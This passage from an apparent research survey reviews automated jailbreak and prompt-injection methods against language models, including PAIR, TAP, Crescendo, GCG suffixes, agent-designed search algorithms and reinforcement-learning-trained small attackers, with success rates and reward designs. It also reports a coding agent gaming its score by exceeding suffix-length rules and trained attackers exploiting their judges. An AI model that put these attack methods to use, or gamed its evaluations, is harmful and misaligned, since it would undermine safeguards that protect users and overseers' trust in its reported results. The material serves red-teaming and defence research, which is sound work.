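Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 requests, using Vicuna 13B as the attacker for both. TAP succeeded more often on every target, and usually with fewer queries. On GPT-4, it succeeded on 90% of the requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 39.6 queries for PAIR. Both methods did worse on Claude 3 Opus, where TAP succeeded on 60% of the requests with an average of 116.2 queries, compared with 24% and 55.0 queries for PAIR.

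They also removed parts of TAP to see what each contributed. The full method jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo on 84% of requests. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even with 40 runs per request. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72% and needed more than twice as many queries. If the attacker drifts away from the request and nothing removes its off-topic prompts, they can fill all ten places and displace the useful ones. Small models may drift more than large ones, which would make the check more important for them.

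In tests against GPT-4 with the same 50 requests, Crescendo succeeded on 98% of the requests at least once in ten conversations, and its average success rate across conversations was 56.2%. PAIR scored 76% and 40.0% on the same two measures. Both methods used GPT-4, a large model, as the attacker. Russinovich and colleagues say Crescendo's performance depends on how capable the attacker is, and their results don't show how well it would work with a small one.

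The PAIR paper compares attackers of different sizes, but only three. The largest, GPT-3.5, succeeded on 69% of requests against Vicuna 13B, compared with 78% for Vicuna 13B itself and 88% for Mixtral. The paper suggests that GPT-3.5's safety tuning hindered it, and that it was easier to make the open models write in the format the software expected. Panfilov and colleagues have since compared more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, which is far better evidence on how size matters.

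A small attacker's success can also depend on a more capable judge. In the TAP experiments, the judge was GPT-4, which chose which prompts to send and which to keep. The attacker had 13 billion parameters, but the system as a whole was not really small. PAIR's main results avoid this problem because the judge was Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta built from a 7B model.

On 100 replies that three experts had labelled, Llama Guard, acting as judge, missed 47% of the real successes and counted 7% of the failures as successes. GPT-4 missed 7% of the successes but counted 16% of the failures as successes. Llama Guard's misses probably make PAIR's success rates too low, though by less than half, because the search continues after a missed success and may find another.

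The basic design has lasted. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), for example, still builds on TAP's search.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP give the attacker model a good deal of outside structure, such as parallel searches and pruning. A model that can plan might need less of it. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026). Their attackers were the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received one set of instructions and then talked to the target for ten turns with no further help. The target could see the whole conversation but not the attacker's reasoning.

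The test covered nine targets and 70 harmful requests, and three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5. A request counted as broken only if a reply scored 5, meaning it gave instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Many individual pairings had far lower success rates.

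| Attacker | Requests broken | Refusals it met |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 2,003 |

These rates also look like best cases. Each is a whole number of requests out of 70, and the published error margins fit a sample of 70, so a request apparently counted as a success if any of the nine targets complied. Between 2.31% and 7.89% of single replies got the top score, depending on the subject. That share is low partly because the early turns of each conversation were meant to be harmless.

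Size alone clearly did not decide the outcome, since Qwen3 235B is a very large model and failed on most requests. Although it was instructed to hide its tactics, it often listed the questions it planned to ask or explained its strategy to the target, which then refused. At times it also confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

Stopping early was a different weakness, found in the stronger attackers. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified the target's answer as harmful, cited safety concerns and ended the conversation. At other times it only summarised what the target had said. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and ask nothing more. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, and its conversations had the highest average harm score, although DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

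The choice of target mattered at least as much. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to two of the 70 requests (2.86%), whichever model attacked it. The rate was 34.29% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 61.43% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of reasoning models weakens the safety of older ones. Their results support this for most of these targets, but Claude 4 Sonnet was about as new as its attackers and resisted them all well.

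As a control, the researchers sent each request directly to the targets. Even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to only 4.28% of them. The conversations evidently helped, but the comparison overstates how much, because each target got each request once in the control and up to 40 messages about it from the four attackers in the main test.

None of this shows that a cheap model can do the same. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B have open weights, but they are far too large to run on an ordinary computer, and the other two attackers are available only through their companies' services.

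*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a 2025 Scale AI study, also used large attackers, most of them safety-tuned models that would normally refuse to help. A human red-teamer first persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assist by arguing that the work would benefit safety. The researchers then gave the same conversation to other models, and it worked on all but two. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing. DeepSeek-R1 misread its role, concluded that the user wanted it to carry out the harmful request itself, and refused. DeepSeek-R1 was the best attacker in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, so an attacker's poor result may be due more to its instructions than to its ability.

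The Scale AI attackers worked in cycles of planning, holding a conversation with the target, and using GPT-4o's verdict to review the result. The record of failed cycles stayed in the attacker's input until it switched strategies. The attacker could try its own strategy and then eight written by human experts, with up to ten cycles for each. Across 200 requests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 jailbroke GPT-4o 97.5% of the time. OpenAI's o3 had the highest success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 60.5%. These rates are again for a very persistent attacker.

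In early trials, the attacker models judged their own attempts and marked many failures as successes. The researchers therefore used the outside judge and had o3 check its positive verdicts before counting them.

Feedback mattered more here than for PAIR. Against GPT-4o, no attacker had a useful attack in the first cycle, and the reasoning models improved faster than the others in later cycles. PAIR's attacker, Mixtral, mostly succeeded immediately or not at all, although its target in that test was also much easier to break. If more capable models are better at learning from failure, small attackers would be at the greatest disadvantage against well-defended targets, where the first idea seldom works.

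### Gradient search on a surrogate

The attacks described so far all produce prompts in ordinary language. Gradient search instead leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually makes no sense to a reader. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker develops the suffix by testing candidates on the small model, rather than having a language model write it.

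GCG tries to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. It measures progress with a loss:

loss = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to start by agreeing. It is about 9.2 when the model gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.0001, and about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5. The method exploits the same shallow safety tuning that makes prefilling work, but does so through the prompt.

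Finding a good suffix is hard because tokens can't change gradually. With 20 tokens in the suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token, and running the model on each would take far too long. GCG instead computes a gradient with one backward pass through the model, which estimates how much each replacement would change the loss. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a token is a large one, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It runs the model on a sample from the list, keeps the replacement with the lowest actual loss and repeats the process.

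The backward calculation passes through every layer of the model, so it requires all the weights. A company's interface returns only text and at most a few probabilities. An attacker with a closed target therefore has to find the suffix on a surrogate and hope that it also works on the target. To make this more likely, Zou and colleagues added up the losses from 25 requests and several surrogates, and searched for a single suffix that worked on all of them. Their surrogates were versions of Vicuna and Guanaco with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

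They tried the results on 388 new requests:

| Target (2023) | No attack | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

This result was striking at the time because suffixes developed on two small surrogates often worked on the leading closed models. The table also shows that transfer was unpredictable. Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, and almost nothing worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues point out that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target for suffixes developed on Vicuna.

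A longer search could also make transfer worse. In one run, success on the closed models rose during the first half and then declined, while the loss on the surrogates kept falling. The later prompts apparently relied on quirks of the surrogates that the closed models did not share.

### Why transfer is unreliable

Later tests mostly found less transfer than Zou and colleagues had. Mehrotra and colleagues tested 50 GCG prompts developed on Vicuna 13B, and none worked on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. Prompts in ordinary language did better. TAP had found 49 of these on Vicuna, and 20 worked on GPT-4o and 4 on Claude 3 Opus. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that developers may have patched their models against GCG, and that meaningless text like GCG's is less likely than ordinary language to affect two models in the same way.

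Meaningless text is also easy to filter out. PAIR's designers tested a filter that rejects prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. They did not adapt either attack to evade it.

Newer work on prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it disobey the instructions it should follow, suggests that a suffix transfers mainly between related models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes developed on Qwen3-4B against other models. They worked roughly 22% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family, including on Qwen3-235B, which is almost 60 times as large as Qwen3-4B. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences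 in training seem to matter much more than differences in size.

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its targets included Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions. An ordinary GCG suffix from a surrogate never worked on it. The researchers then switched to a related surrogate with a similar defence and improved the suffix on copies saved at successive stages of that surrogate's defence training. The resulting suffix succeeded 63.9% of the time on the target, without using the target's weights. Suffixes from Mistral and Qwen surrogates still had a 0% success rate. A developer that releases a small, defended relative of its main model may therefore give attackers a useful surrogate, at least if it also releases the intermediate copies.

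The refusal direction, a pattern of activity inside a model associated with refusing, partly explains which suffixes transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best predictor of transfer was how far a suffix pushed the model's internal state away from that direction. Requests that produced a strong refusal signal were harder to jailbreak. Related models may represent refusal in similar ways, which would fit the results on model families, though that link is a guess.

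GCG can fail even when its suffix doesn't have to transfer to another model. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG, with full access to the weights, succeeded on 77% of requests on a Mistral model but only 5% on Llama 3 8B. Measured success rates for the same model also vary a lot. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Zou and colleagues measured 56% when they searched for a separate suffix for each request, while PAIR's designers measured 2% with other requests and a stricter judge.

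### Coding agents that design the search

In all these methods, software carried out a search that people had designed. *Claudini* (2026) instead used coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, to design the search. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of more than 30 published methods related to GCG. It wrote a new variant, tested it with a fixed amount of computing, studied the result and tried again.

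One test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms directly on that model, using a single harmful message. The researchers then ran the algorithms on 40 new messages about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithm got the model to label 80% of these messages safe, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. A separate run of the agent produced a different algorithm that reached 75%. To complete a jailbreak, an attacker who gets past such a filter must still get an answer from the model behind it.

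The other test is closer to practising on small models. The agents developed their algorithms on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, where the task was to make the models output random tokens. The researchers then used the best algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model that is unrelated to the three practice models and specially trained to resist such attacks. An attack succeeded if the model printed one harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the strongest published method reached 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings.

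The algorithm carried over from the 7B models to the 70B model, but it had to find a new suffix for each attack by computing gradients on the 70B model, so the attacker needed that model's weights. This is quite different from the transfer that Zou and colleagues reported, and it doesn't expose a model whose owner keeps the weights private.

The agents that devised the algorithms were frontier models, and only the practice targets were small. Besides Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers tried GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and Kimi did about as well as Claude. The agents mostly recombined published ideas and tuned the details. They did much worse without the library of earlier methods. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game the score, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. These gains disappeared on new test cases.

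*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) uses the same kind of agent against targets that return only text. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a program that produces jailbreak prompts, other models judge the results, and the agent keeps an edit if the score goes up. Late in a run against GPT-4.1, the success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. The models that wrote the prompts in this comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4, were also large.

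They then collected successful prompts into two sets of 200 and tried them on other models. One set had an average success rate of 40% on five models not used to develop it, compared with 23% for the best existing set. Weaker models accounted for much of that 40% average, and the rate on GPT-5.2 was 3%. The agent developed the other set against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini from the start, and its success rates were 12.2% on GPT-5.4, 26.8% on o4-mini and 8.5% on GPT-5.2. The two runs cost $116 and took about 15 hours in total.

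The prompts for the strongest targets were also unreliable. When Gautam and colleagues resent prompts that had worked once on GPT-5.4, the prompts succeeded only about 29% of the time.

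## What does training a small model as an attacker add?

PAIR and TAP start a new search, often of dozens of prompts, for every harmful request. Training does much of that searching in advance by adjusting the attacker's weights over many requests. The trained model may then need only one or two prompts per request. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call such models amortized investigators, meaning that the work of searching is spread over many requests.

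### How the attacker learns

Most of these attackers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Here the attacker writes prompts, the reward is the judge's score for the target's answer, and only the attacker's weights change.

Several of the studies from 2026 use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same request, and the software compares their rewards:

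advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four prompts receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25. The successful prompt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the attacker will write more prompts like the successful one. It doesn't need examples of working jailbreaks or explanations of why they worked.

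The attacker learns to do whatever raises its reward, which may not be what its designers intended. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe attackers that answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt to make the target answer it. The researchers set part of the reward to zero whenever this happened. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) had a similar problem in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. When they trained an attacker on one goal and used a simple detection program as the judge, the attacks became less complex and more often exploited the program's rules. Training on many goals, each with its own written scoring guide, mostly prevented this.

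Rewards also have to match the kind of attack. A jailbreak reward can measure how willing the target is to comply. *Learning to Inject*, a 2026 study, points out that this measure is a poor guide for prompt injection, because a more compliant model may still not take the particular action the attacker wants.

### When nearly every attempt fails

If all four prompts in the group fail, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. This is the normal situation at the start of training against a well-defended model. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often a group of K prompts is informative, meaning that it contains at least one success and one failure. If each prompt succeeds with probability s, then:

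chance of an informative group = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With groups of ten prompts, only about 1% of groups are informative when one prompt in a thousand succeeds. The share rises to 65% at a success rate of 10% and to 99.8% at 50%, then falls to about 10% when the target is so easy that 99% of prompts succeed. The attacker therefore learns fastest from a target it already beats some of the time.

The attacker's own safety tuning can also hinder its training. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that their 9B attacker often refused to write attack prompts when trained directly against a hard target. They had to weaken its refusals slightly before direct training could begin.

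One remedy is to give partial credit to failed attempts that come closer than others. If four failed prompts receive rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the third gets an advantage of about +1.4. Bullwinkel and colleagues score the attacker's prompt as well as the target's reply, giving credit to prompts that stay on the original request, follow the assigned strategy and make sense.

In 2025, the research organisation Transluce introduced the propensity bound, a more mathematical kind of partial credit. It takes answers from a modified version of the target that complies more easily, then adjusts the reward according to how likely the original target is to give the same answers. If a prompt raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, an ordinary test of a few dozen attempts would almost certainly show no successes either way, but the propensity bound would reward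 the improvement. The calculation uses the target's probabilities, so it best suits open-weight targets.

**Easier targets.** The other remedy is to include a target the attacker can beat. RL-Hammer, a prompt injection method from 2025, trains the attacker on a hard target and an easy one together. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes 8B attackers trained this way, including one trained on GPT-5.6-Luna alongside an undefended open-weight model. The attacker has some successes against the easy target from the start, but it may learn tactics that fail on the hard one.

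Burzyński and colleagues gradually make the target harder to attack during training. Their attacker starts on a version of the target that rarely refuses, and whenever it succeeds often enough, the software restores some of the target's safety tuning, until the last stage uses the original model. The steps have to be small, because attackers made no progress after the last of the safety tuning was restored in one large step.

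To test this, Burzyński and colleagues chose requests on which thousands of earlier prompts had all failed. They trained a separate attacker for each request against Gemma 4 31B (with and without reasoning) and gpt-oss-120b, for twelve combinations of request and target. A reply counted as a success only if it met every item in a strict scoring guide. Direct training succeeded in one of the twelve combinations, and the propensity bound did little better. The gradual method had the highest average success rate in all twelve. However, its success rate for a single attempt ranged from under 1% to 61%, and some training runs never succeeded.

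The order changed when Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight requests together and tested it on 39 others. Against Gemma, single attempts succeeded 60.0% of the time with the propensity bound, 44.2% with the gradual method and 7.0% with direct training. Against gpt-oss-120b the three were much closer, at 62.8%, 54.3% and 56.4%. As Transluce proposed earlier, a mixed set of requests probably includes some easy ones, and learning from those helps the attacker with the harder ones. The propensity bound and the gradual method seem to matter most when every request is hard.

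The gradual method and the propensity bound, as Burzyński and colleagues used them, both require the target's weights. Yin and colleagues showed that an attacker with ordinary text access can get a similar benefit by training on a series of different models. They trained a 4B attacker to write prompt injections and tested it on 560 cases in which an AI agent reads text that an outsider could have altered. Training directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra gave a 0% success rate even with ten attempts per case, as did RL-Hammer. After training on a sequence of increasingly resistant models, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. With a single attempt, it succeeded in 69.6% and 18.3% of cases, respectively.

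The attacker's success depended heavily on which models it practiced on. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases on Luna when the first stage was one small OpenAI model, but in 1.4% when the first stage was another. Leaving Luna out of the sequence cut the success rate on Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. Yin and colleagues conclude that the attacker must already succeed occasionally against each new model before training on it, and that ordering the practice models from weak to strong isn't enough.

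### Transluce's attacker and the leading models of 2025

Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt of Transluce gave the best-known demonstration in September 2025, in *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents*. Their attacker was Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that was already more than a year old. They used 48 tasks, each of which asked for dangerous instructions about weapons materials, explosives or illegal drugs. The main run gave these results:

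| Target (2025) | Success with a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% |
| GPT-5-main | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 28% |

Further training against Claude Opus 4.1 raised the attack success rate from 34% to 65%. An 8B attacker could break two of the four targets on most tasks with its first prompt. All four have since been replaced, but they were among the strongest models available at the time.

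Training most clearly reduces the number of attempts an attack needs. On GPT-4.1, the trained attacker succeeded 95% of the time with a single attempt, compared with 5% for Best-of-N, a method that tries many variations of the same request. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Best-of-N, because even a 5% chance can add up to a high success rate over a few dozen attempts. But needing fewer attempts matters if the target's owner watches for repeated suspicious requests.

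The attacker trained jointly on all 48 tasks, so its success rates mainly measure performance on tasks it had practised. The later experiment by Burzyński and colleagues used 47 of the same tasks but kept the training and test tasks separate. Attackers trained with the better methods still succeeded on most attempts at unfamiliar tasks, so the skill seems to carry over, at least to closely related requests on the same target.

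It is less certain how dangerous the answers were. Transluce made only limited checks of their accuracy. Burzyński and colleagues had several other judge models rescore a sample of their results. Different judges agreed on 78% to 90% of the verdicts, and some accepted answers that others rejected as technically flawed. Even if all the judges agreed, an answer could still be wrong. Transluce also found that safeguards outside the models blocked many attacks, so the rates in the table probably overstate how often an attacker could have succeeded against the finished products.

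### Slingshot and a target that can act

When the target can take actions, software can check whether a forbidden action happened, which removes some of the uncertainty about judges. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, used such checks to train an attacker called Slingshot. The target was a 32B Qwen2.5 assistant with tools for tasks such as managing email, bank accounts and travel bookings in a simulated environment. Slingshot, built on the 7B Qwen2.5 model, had no tools and could only talk to the assistant. It succeeded if the assistant carried out a specified action that the assistant would normally refuse, such as revealing private data.

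The reward combines several of the ideas above:

reward = (success + coherence) × penalties

Success is 1 if the forbidden action took place and 0 otherwise. Coherence is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how sensible the attack was, so failed attempts could still earn some reward. The penalties reduce the reward if the assistant refused, ended the conversation or received gibberish. Nellessen and Kachman also trained Slingshot against an easy and a hard version of the assistant in equal proportion. The hard version's instructions told it to be alert to security risks.

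They tested the result on 41 tasks that were not in the training set, with 100 attempts at each:

| | Untrained 7B model | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one attempt | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| Success within ten attempts | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| Attempts that the assistant refused | 66.8% | 10.0% |
| Average attempts before success, on tasks it solved | 52.3 | 1.3 |

The untrained model in this table was told to act as an attacker and given a description of possible strategies. Its score is low partly because Nellessen and Kachman kept only tasks on which it succeeded at most 6% of the time and failed mostly because of refusals. The test tasks may also resemble the training tasks more than "held-out" suggests, because the researchers made the full set of 575 by writing a smaller number of scenarios and changing details such as the kind of data to steal. The improvement is still far too large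 for task selection alone to explain.

Slingshot's success rate was 67% with one attempt and 80.4% with ten. If every task had a 67% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts would almost always succeed, so Slingshot must have solved many tasks almost every time and others rarely or never. More attempts would help little with the tasks that remain. By contrast, ten attempts raised the untrained model's success rate about ninefold.

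Nellessen and Kachman expected Slingshot to learn elaborate persuasion, but it learned to use short, forceful commands that look more like instructions to a computer than conversation. Allowing it up to three messages instead of one hardly helped, with its best success rate during training rising from 73.1% to 77.4%. Crescendo, by contrast, depends on building up to a request over several turns, although it was tested on different targets and tasks.

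Removing the coherence score lowered the success rate from 67.0% to 58.5%, and removing the penalty for gibberish led to very long prompts that mostly repeated themselves. Partial credit was useful here but not essential, probably because successes were never very rare. The untrained model already succeeded on the training tasks between 6% and 20% of the time. The comparison is a little uneven, since one version trained on conversations and the other on single messages.

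The training took about 39 hours on four data-centre graphics processors. Burzyński and colleagues report roughly similar costs, around $50 to train an attacker on one request and $200 to train one on several. A hobbyist could therefore easily afford to train an attacker, once somebody has worked out the method.

### Why unlocking a model is not enough

In one test, training a small model as an attacker made it much more successful, while unlocking it so that it no longer refused to help gave no advantage. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the target, allowed conversations of up to five turns, and measured the share of requests for which a separate classifier judged a reply harmful. On the HarmBench set of requests, an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B model with instructions for attacking succeeded 60.0% of the time. An unlocked version of the same model succeeded 55.0% of the time, and the version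 they had trained as an attacker succeeded 91.0% of the time.

Other unlocked models did much worse. An unlocked Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on about 14% of requests at best. An unlocked GPT-4o, which is far larger, succeeded on about 12% with ordinary multi-turn attacks and 35.5% with Crescendo. At least in these models, being willing to help with an attack evidently did not make a model good at attacking.

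Training can provide both together. Bullwinkel and colleagues started with ordinary safety-tuned models. One of these, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B, almost never produced a successful attack at first because it tended to identify the task as adversarial and censor its output. They added a reward for reasoning that was brief and committed to the attack, and the model overcame this self-censorship after about ten training steps. It finished with single-prompt success rates of 71.0% on HarmBench and 79.1% on AdvBench. Safety tuning in the attacker slows training, but it doesn't seem to offer lasting protection when someone else controls the weights.

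After training, the smaller attackers were not far behind the larger ones. Training raised the 7B attacker's score on HarmBench in multi-turn conversations from 37.0% to 84.5%. SEMA, an earlier method that writes all the turns of a conversation in advance, reached 80.5% with a 3B attacker and 84.5% with a 14B one. Before training, the gap between the 7B and 14B Qwen models was 23 points, so training seems to make up for much of the difference in size.

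The attackers learn quite a narrow skill, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers gradually settled on a few ways of presenting a request, and two published methods for preserving variety did little to prevent it. Burzyński and colleagues found that separate training runs also arrived at similar strategies, often giving the target an expert role and presenting the request as academic work. Reinforcement learning encourages this convergence because once one approach works reliably, alternatives rarely earn a better reward. A developer who uses such an attacker to look for weaknesses may therefore find the same one thousands of times. The convergence could also help defenders, who would have fewer patterns to block.

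### Do the skills carry over to new goals?

An attacker that can pursue any goal described in ordinary language would be more useful than one limited to a few kinds of request. Padmakumar and colleagues tried to build one from Qwen3-8B. For each goal, such as getting a model to write malware, a much larger Qwen model produced examples, possible disguises and a guide for scoring the replies. The attacker used the examples and disguises to write its prompts. Its reward was lowest for output from which the software could not extract a prompt, higher for a usable prompt that failed, and highest for one that worked.

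On goals from its training, the best version of the attacker raised the average success rate from 33.89% to 85%. On goals it had not trained on, the rate rose only from 20.87% to 29.35%. Another version reached 37.8% on the new goals, but the researchers' validation test had not selected it as the best.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because a language model judged the practised goals, while programs that look for specific patterns judged the new ones. For some new goals, the success rate was zero before and after training because the automatically written instructions had changed the goal into something the program didn't measure. The true gain on new goals may therefore be larger than it appears.

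There is also direct evidence that the attacker overfit, meaning it learned details of the training material that don't apply elsewhere. With more passes through the training data, it kept improving on the goals it had practised, but its success on some of the new ones peaked earlier. The final tests targeted Qwen3-8B itself and Gemma 3 12B, so they don't show how such an attacker would do against a large, well-defended model.

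This result looks worse than Burzyński and colleagues' result on 39 unfamiliar tasks, but those tasks were all of the same general kind as the practised ones. An attacker that has learned to get one kind of dangerous instructions can apparently get others by the same approach. It is much less useful when the new goal calls for a different kind of output.

### Do the skills carry over to new targets?

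Transfer matters because it would let an attacker train against a model on its own hardware and send only a few prompts to the real target. Results so far are very uneven. An attacker that Transluce trained only against gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, succeeded on 89% of single attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but 2% against OpenAI's GPT-5-main. Suffixes found by gradient search transfer best within a model family, but sharing a developer with the target did not help in this case.

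Nellessen and Kachman tried Slingshot on other assistants without further training, and ran the untrained model on the same tasks:

| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, attack instructions | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
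| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Training added only about 15 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising the success rate from 40.7% for an untrained model with plain instructions to 56.0%. The untrained rate was already high because Gemini was more likely to carry out the tasks, which the Qwen assistant usually refused. Training added about 65 points on the model that Slingshot had trained against. Even on the 72B model from the same family, the attack succeeded only 14.4% of the time.

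Training made the attacker worse against GPT-5 Nano, which refused 99.0% of Slingshot's attempts, a higher rate than for the untrained model. GPT-5 Nano seems to treat the forceful style that worked on Qwen as suspicious. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, also refused nearly everything, so a target needn't be new or large to resist a transferred attack.

Slingshot succeeded 39.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta built from Llama 3.1 8B to resist prompt injection, but only 11.5% of the time against the original Llama model. Nellessen and Kachman emphasise this result most, and suggest that training against one kind of attack can weaken a model's defences against others.

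There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, Meta-SecAlign's defence relies on keeping untrusted text in a separate part of the input, and Nellessen and Kachman ran it without this separation. They argue that many real systems would do the same, and that Slingshot's messages reach the assistant directly as user instructions, which it is meant to follow. Their test is therefore fair for a model dropped into an ordinary system, but it doesn't test the defence as designed. Second, the untrained attacker already succeeded 20.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 0.4% against the original, so much of the gap existed before Slingshot's training. That training added 19 points on one model and 11 on the other, a much smaller difference than the headline figures suggest. Meta-SecAlign does appear to refuse less in general, which fits Nellessen and Kachman's explanation.

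Attackers that train against stronger targets seem to transfer better. Yin and colleagues tested the attacker that had finished its training on GPT-5.6-Terra against six other recent models. It had some success against all of them, and on GPT-6-Luna it succeeded in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as their training target because a relatively strong target produced more transferable attacks. Their best attacker succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models it had not trained on, although all three were small and older than GPT-4.1.

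An attacker's skill plausibly carries over more easily from hard targets to easy ones than the other way round. This fits the practice sequences that Yin and colleagues tried, in which an attacker trained only on a small, weak model gained almost nothing against Terra. The pattern doesn't always hold, because difficulty depends on the kind of attack. A model that resists one style may be vulnerable to another, as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash were to Slingshot's.

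Even partial transfer can give the attacker a head start. On Muse-Spark-1.2, the attacker from Yin and colleagues succeeded in 35.5% of cases within ten attempts without extra training, and in 82.3% after training against that model. Developers can use the same head start to test each new model. OpenAI does this with an internal attacker, GPT-Red, and also uses the attacker's prompts to train its models.

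Nellessen and Kachman warn that a provider can't rely on spotting suspicious use of its service, because an attacker can first learn a target's weaknesses "entirely on local hardware". Their results support this for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 but not for GPT-5 Nano or Claude 3 Haiku. Against the most resistant models, the successful attackers had mostly trained on the target itself or on a model nearly as resistant. If the target is available only through a company's service, training on it requires sending many prompts that fail, which gives the company a chance to notice the attack.

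## How weak can the attacker be?

An 8B attacker can break much stronger models once it has trained against them. Without that training, an attacker's success depends far more on its general ability. Panfilov and colleagues measured this dependence in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, first posted in May 2025. In the February 2026 revision, they changed "laws" in the title to "trends", which fits the results better because the pattern is clear but has important exceptions.

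### More than 600 pairs of attacker and target

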